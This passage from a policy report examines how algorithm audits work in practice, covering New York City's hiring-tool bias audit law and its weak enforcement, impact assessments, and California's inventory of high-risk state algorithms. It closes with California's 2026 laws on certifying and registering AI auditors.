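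On these assumptions, 70% of the ratios they examined could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this is an extreme case, because the unknown applicants are unlikely all to come from one group. When they assumed that unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as known ones, the share fell to 28%. Both figures include every ratio that could be too low, so they don't show how many actually are. The calculation does show that many of the tables shouldn't reassure readers much, even when the ratios in them look good.

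Some audits had worse defects:

- About 16% of the reports used test data. In some cases, auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores favour no group except by chance, so an audit of them can't detect a biased tool.
- In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1. This should be impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, as the rules require.
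- One auditor awarded passes, including to tools for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which it had failed anyone.
- Of 25 reports from 2023, the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13, although the law requires a new audit every year if the employer keeps using the tool.

Local Law 144 led several employers to post impact ratios for HireVue tools where anyone could read them without signing an agreement. ORCAA's 2021 report had contained no impact ratio for any real HireVue assessment. But the reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to include results from the same underlying analyses. This may be legal, since the law allows employers to pool data, but someone applying to JetBlue can't tell how much of the data in its report comes from JetBlue.

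### Enforcement

DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. In June 2025, its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill that gap when the law passed (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She promised to continue an "education-first approach". In a paper presented that month, Gerchick and colleagues reported that they knew of no enforcement action under the law.

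The lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying. An applicant who never gets a notice has no reason to suspect that software rejected her, let alone that the employer gave its score more weight than her interview.

Those who did suspect something could have trouble reporting it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department received two complaints, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026), a local news story produced with AI assistance.

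The comptroller also checked the department's own reviews. DCWP had examined the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. These were not proven breaches, but the department had missed possible defects even in documents that employers had put on their websites. The staff also found that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, and called its enforcement "ineffective".

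DCWP accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It agreed to fix the routing of complaints, train its staff, and interview employers or have them demonstrate their tools where appropriate. The interviews and demonstrations could help most, because someone has to look inside a company to learn how much weight it gives a score. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas but doesn't discuss how far that power extends under Local Law 144.

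The department has changed in 2026. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and WilmerHale reports that he has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The firm lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described his AI strategy as emphasising enforcing existing laws. But as of early December, the city does not appear to have announced a fine under Local Law 144.

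The duties on employers also appear unchanged. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but does not amend the audit law. In May 2026 Council Member Julie Won proposed an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight inside DCWP. The office would run a complaint portal covering hiring, housing, credit and city services, and could recommend enforcement but not impose fines.

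## What would make audits hold AI makers to account?

The movement to hold AI accountable, which Johnson covered in WIRED on 2 December 2021, had several demands. New York's councillors had just voted to require employers to have their hiring tools audited. The same month Deborah Raji, lead author of the SMACTR paper on internal audits, told a Stanford conference that outside auditors needed legal protection and access to companies' data. In Britain the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI policy, was designing an impact assessment for health data. In 2022 members of Congress reintroduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have put the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in charge of impact assessments for automated decisions.

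These proposals differ in who has the job of finding harm. An impact assessment leaves most of that job to the organisation that wants to use the system.

### How an impact assessment works

The Ada Lovelace Institute published its design in 2022 as *Algorithmic impact assessment*. It was meant for the National Medical Imaging Platform, a planned NHS collection of medical images that researchers and companies could use to develop AI. Anyone who wanted the data would have to go through seven steps:

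1. The applicants write down whom their system might help or harm, and how.
2. The platform's data access committee filters the applications.
3. A panel of patients and members of the public discusses the project's possible impacts in a workshop.
4. The applicants work the panel's points into their assessment.
5. The committee decides whether to grant access, given the risks and what the applicants propose to do about them.
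6. The platform publishes the assessment.
7. The applicants revisit it over time, for example after a major redesign of the model.

Most of the accountability here comes from the workshop and the committee's decision. Applicants have to hear from people with no stake in the product, and the committee can turn them down. But that power depends on controlling the data, so a company that trains a model on its own data doesn't need the committee's permission.

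The usual objection to impact assessments is that the organisation under assessment decides what counts as harm. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), an article about Raji's conference proposal, she treats them as a kind of internal audit. She says companies tend to do them before launch, focus on the system's intended users (such as a police department) rather than the people it may hurt, and rarely publish them. The British design partly addresses this with its panel and publication step. But the applicants still write both drafts, so they can understate a harm the panel raised unless the committee notices.

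### California counts its own algorithms

A California law passed in 2023 requires state agencies to report their own use of high-risk automated decision systems to the Department of Technology every year. A system is high-risk if it assists or replaces human decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people.

In May 2025 Johnson reported for CalMatters that the department had surveyed nearly 200 state bodies and none had reported such a system, though he knew of at least two that might qualify. The prison system gave most inmates recidivism scores, using tools that included COMPAS, which earlier reporting had found to be racially biased. The Employment Development Department had paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people over the 2020 holidays after Thomson Reuters software scored their claims for fraud. About 600,000 of those claims later proved legitimate.

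Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told Johnson that it was up to agencies to interpret the law and that "I only know what they report back up to us". Johnson also found that legislative staff had estimated three times that assessing the state's consequential algorithms under a separate bill would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, even though agencies had reported none. Porat suggested that agencies might be planning future systems, but said he couldn't fully explain the discrepancy.

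A year later, Johnson reported in *California Admits Using High-Risk AI* that the state now counted six systems in use. The table draws on the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory*, in which each agency also describes how it guards against error and bias.

| System | Agency | What it does | Checks on accuracy or bias that the agency lists |
|---|---|---|---|
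| COMPAS | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Scores prisoners' needs to guide rehabilitation plans | Periodic validation by outside researchers; staff can override scores |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Predicts felony arrest within three years of release to parole | Revalidation by the University of California, Irvine |
| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Recommends responses to parole violations, and whether to end parole | Internal tests; reports on when staff depart from its advice |
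| Proctorio | California State University | Flags possible cheating in remote exams | None |
| Turnitin AI writing detector | California State University | Estimates whether AI wrote a student's work | None |
| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Employment Development Department | Scores unemployment claims for risk of fraud | Performance monitoring with the vendor; internal reviews |

The university describes appeals for both of its systems. But it cites studies in which AI writing detectors wrongly flagged human work, especially by non-native English writers, and lists no test of its own for such errors. An outside auditor can use the inventory to see which systems to examine and which agencies admit to having done little, but the inventory is not itself an audit.

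New technology can't explain most of the change from zero to six, since the prisons had used COMPAS for at least a decade. The definition may explain part of it. The law names six areas (housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice), and an official who read the list literally could have decided that unemployment insurance wasn't covered. That would have been a poor reading, because the word "including" before the list shows that the areas are examples. Even that reading wouldn't excuse leaving out COMPAS, since criminal justice is on the list.

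According to Johnson, the California Department of Technology attributed the higher count to more thorough checking, including meetings with agencies. But the department describes interviewing the agencies that had reported a high-risk system. Such interviews help remove systems that don't belong on the list but are a poor way to find ones that agencies left off. Six agencies withdrew seven systems in total, most for sensible reasons. One was a cybersecurity tool, and another was a camera system with its automated features switched off. The transport department argued, among other things, that its traffic research software did not "substantially assist" human decisions. Its argument that the software affected no individual was better, because the law says only "assist". The word "substantially" in New York's law allowed many employers to avoid that law.

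Exemptions also shaped both counts. The law exempts the courts, the University of California, local governments and school districts. Johnson noted that courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties were already testing an AI tool that drafts orders. The 2026 inventory also omits the state's own AI assistant, Poppy, and California State University's contract for ChatGPT. Those omissions may be correct, because a general assistant doesn't necessarily help make decisions about people, but some users may use it that way without telling the department.

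Johnson's comparison worked as an outside check without access to any code. He looked at what agencies had already done in public and asked why it was missing from their answers. Outsiders can't tell whether his article led to the fuller count. The method also only catches systems that somebody already knows about, which is presumably why he has been asking readers to send CalMatters tips for its own inventory.

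### What auditors asked for

Raji's proposal had three parts. A national incident reporting system would collect complaints of harm, so auditors would know where to look first. An oversight board would certify auditors, set standards and supervise their work. Certified outside auditors would get access to company data through a regulator, even if the company objected. She thought the FTC could do much of this because it already had investigative powers, a database of consumer complaints and experience of vetting auditors. She also wanted legal protection, since some companies had used anti-hacking laws or civil suits to stop people from collecting data about their systems.

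Incident reports would have helped in California, where hundreds of thousands of people with legitimate claims lost their benefits at Christmas. That many complaints would have drawn attention to the fraud software whether or not the agency called it high-risk. Incident reports would do less for job applicants in New York, who often don't know that software rejected them. Certification also has a drawback, because if only certified auditors get data, whoever runs the certification board can shut out a troublesome journalist or campaign group.

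Raji tested the profession's views in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), which she wrote with Sasha Costanza-Chock and Joy Buolamwini. They catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved or bore on algorithm audits, surveyed the group anonymously, received 152 responses, and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They made six recommendations:

- require owners and operators of AI systems to undergo independent audits against clearly defined standards
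- notify people when an algorithm helps make a decision about them
- make auditors disclose the key parts of their findings so that peers can review them
- take account of real-world harm, including through standard ways of reporting incidents
- involve the people most likely to be harmed in the audit
- evaluate auditors formally, and perhaps accredit them.

The respondents were largely people who audit algorithms or work closely with those who do, so their support for compulsory audits, like the startups', is unsurprising. But their practical experience still makes them a good source on the obstacles auditors face.

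New York had already adopted a version of the first three recommendations by requiring independent audits, notices to applicants and published results. It left out the "clearly defined standards", since no impact ratio counts as a failure, and hardly anyone checked which employers should have had an audit. None of the six recommendations deals directly with this lack of checking. An audit requirement needs an official who can ask a company why it has published nothing and fine it if it has no good reason.

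### AI Now's objection

The AI Now Institute thinks much of this effort is misdirected. It argues that audits, impact assessments and data access are all procedures, which a rich company can absorb as a cost of doing business. It would prefer bright-line rules, which forbid a practice outright. It also points out that nobody has settled which harms auditors should look for, and that technology companies are writing the methods themselves. Cathy O'Neil, who sells audits, has said she would never take on "auditing Facebook" because the harms are too diffuse for any template.

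Audits also tend to check whether a system works well, but people may not want it even if it does. An interview tool that scored faces would get through a New York bias audit if its pass rates were perfectly equal across groups. HireVue dropped facial analysis without auditors telling it to.

Supporters of audits reply that people are being hurt now and need evidence. Raji says that letting their representatives ask questions, collect proof and try to stop a harmful use is "step zero". AI Now partly agrees, and credits outside audits such as Buolamwini and Gebru's study of facial analysis with galvanising campaigns against harmful AI. Campaigners would probably struggle to win a ban without such audits.

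So the objection is strong against audits that a company commissions and no standard governs, but weak against third-party audits. The claim that audits displace tougher rules is harder to judge. In May 2026 California legislators dropped SB 1248, which would have barred state employees from relying solely on an automated system for a decision. A few months later they passed two laws on auditing. AI Now would predict this pattern, but SB 1248 died in the appropriations process along with many other bills, and nothing suggests that the auditing laws replaced it.

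### California's two auditing laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Both regulate auditors. Neither requires an AI company to hire one.

SB 813 creates a class of approved auditors called independent verification organizations. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to work out how auditors apply, what qualifies them and what would make them lose their status. The agency has to consider whether they can assess an AI system's risks, employ enough technical experts and stay independent of the company they assess. That company may pay them at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

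*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, says the framework is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January. The reward for taking part is modest. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

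Earlier drafts would have given companies far more. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), the bill at first offered civil immunity for harms caused by certified AI. Another draft, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person showed otherwise. Dropping such protection was a good decision, because companies able to buy it through certification would have had a strong incentive to look for the most lenient certifier. Rumman Chowdhury warned Johnson about this race to the bottom in 2021.

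AB 1405 is stricter, at least with auditors. By 1 January 2029 the same agency must open a public registry, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. That definition probably doesn't cover a researcher who tests a chatbot from the outside.

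Registered auditors have to follow several rules on independence:

- They can't audit a company if they have an interest in it that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement, though a reasonable fee doesn't count as one.
- They can't audit their own work.
- Individual auditors can't seek or accept a job with the company during the audit.
- A firm can't assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for whatever is under audit.

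An earlier draft, preserved in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. Without that rule, an auditor who hopes for a job at the company can take one as soon as the report is finished. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead, and their own board investigates complaints against them. The agency may investigate complaints against other auditors, remove them from the registry and refer cases to the attorney general.

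The auditor's report must describe its scope, results and limitations, including any material gaps in the auditor's access or evidence. Such a rule would have been useful in the HireVue dispute. But the report goes to the company, and neither law requires anyone to publish it. Organisations approved under SB 813 report to the legislature every year on their methods and funding, but not on what they found at any particular company, so Californians will be able to look up who audits AI and how without learning whether a given system passed.

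### The opposition, and the audits still to come

Business groups opposed both bills. The Business Software Alliance (2025), which represents software companies, opposed AB 1405, as did the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups. In a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators, the Chamber and the trade groups argued that auditors need certification, professional standards and real consequences for misconduct, and that AI auditing was still "virtually non-existent" as a profession.

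Much of that is true, and it reads like an argument for a registry. As an argument against requiring audits, it is circular, because few people will train as auditors if every company can refuse to be audited. The Chamber had a better objection to SB 813, which at that stage would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards for AI in every industry. The Chamber doubted that any seven people could know enough to do that. The final law has no commission and relies on working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

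Legislators had already tried several times to require audits. According to the committee's analysis, bills on frontier models, health care and companion chatbots began with an audit requirement that was later removed, and California had never enacted one. A draft of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most advanced models, would have required annual third-party audits to be sent to the attorney general.

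Some AI companies now want more than California has passed. OpenAI welcomed the laws in CIO Dive as a step in the right direction, but its blog post that day also said it would prefer the federal government to require independent assessments. Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that evaluators should see unredacted risk reports, question the company and publish their own reviews. Large companies can afford such rules more easily than small ones, so their support is partly self-interested, but they are asking for scrutiny that the trade groups resisted.

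CalMatters published Johnson's story on mandatory audits, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), on 6 October. Four weeks earlier, Newsom had signed two laws that stop short of requiring such audits.

Illinois legislators went further in May 2026 with SB 315, which would require large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire outside auditors every year, give the auditors the materials they need and publish summaries of the findings. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". California may try again too. On 7 December, Washenko (2026) reported in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* on the proposed Assure Act, which would put outside safety auditors inside the largest developers.
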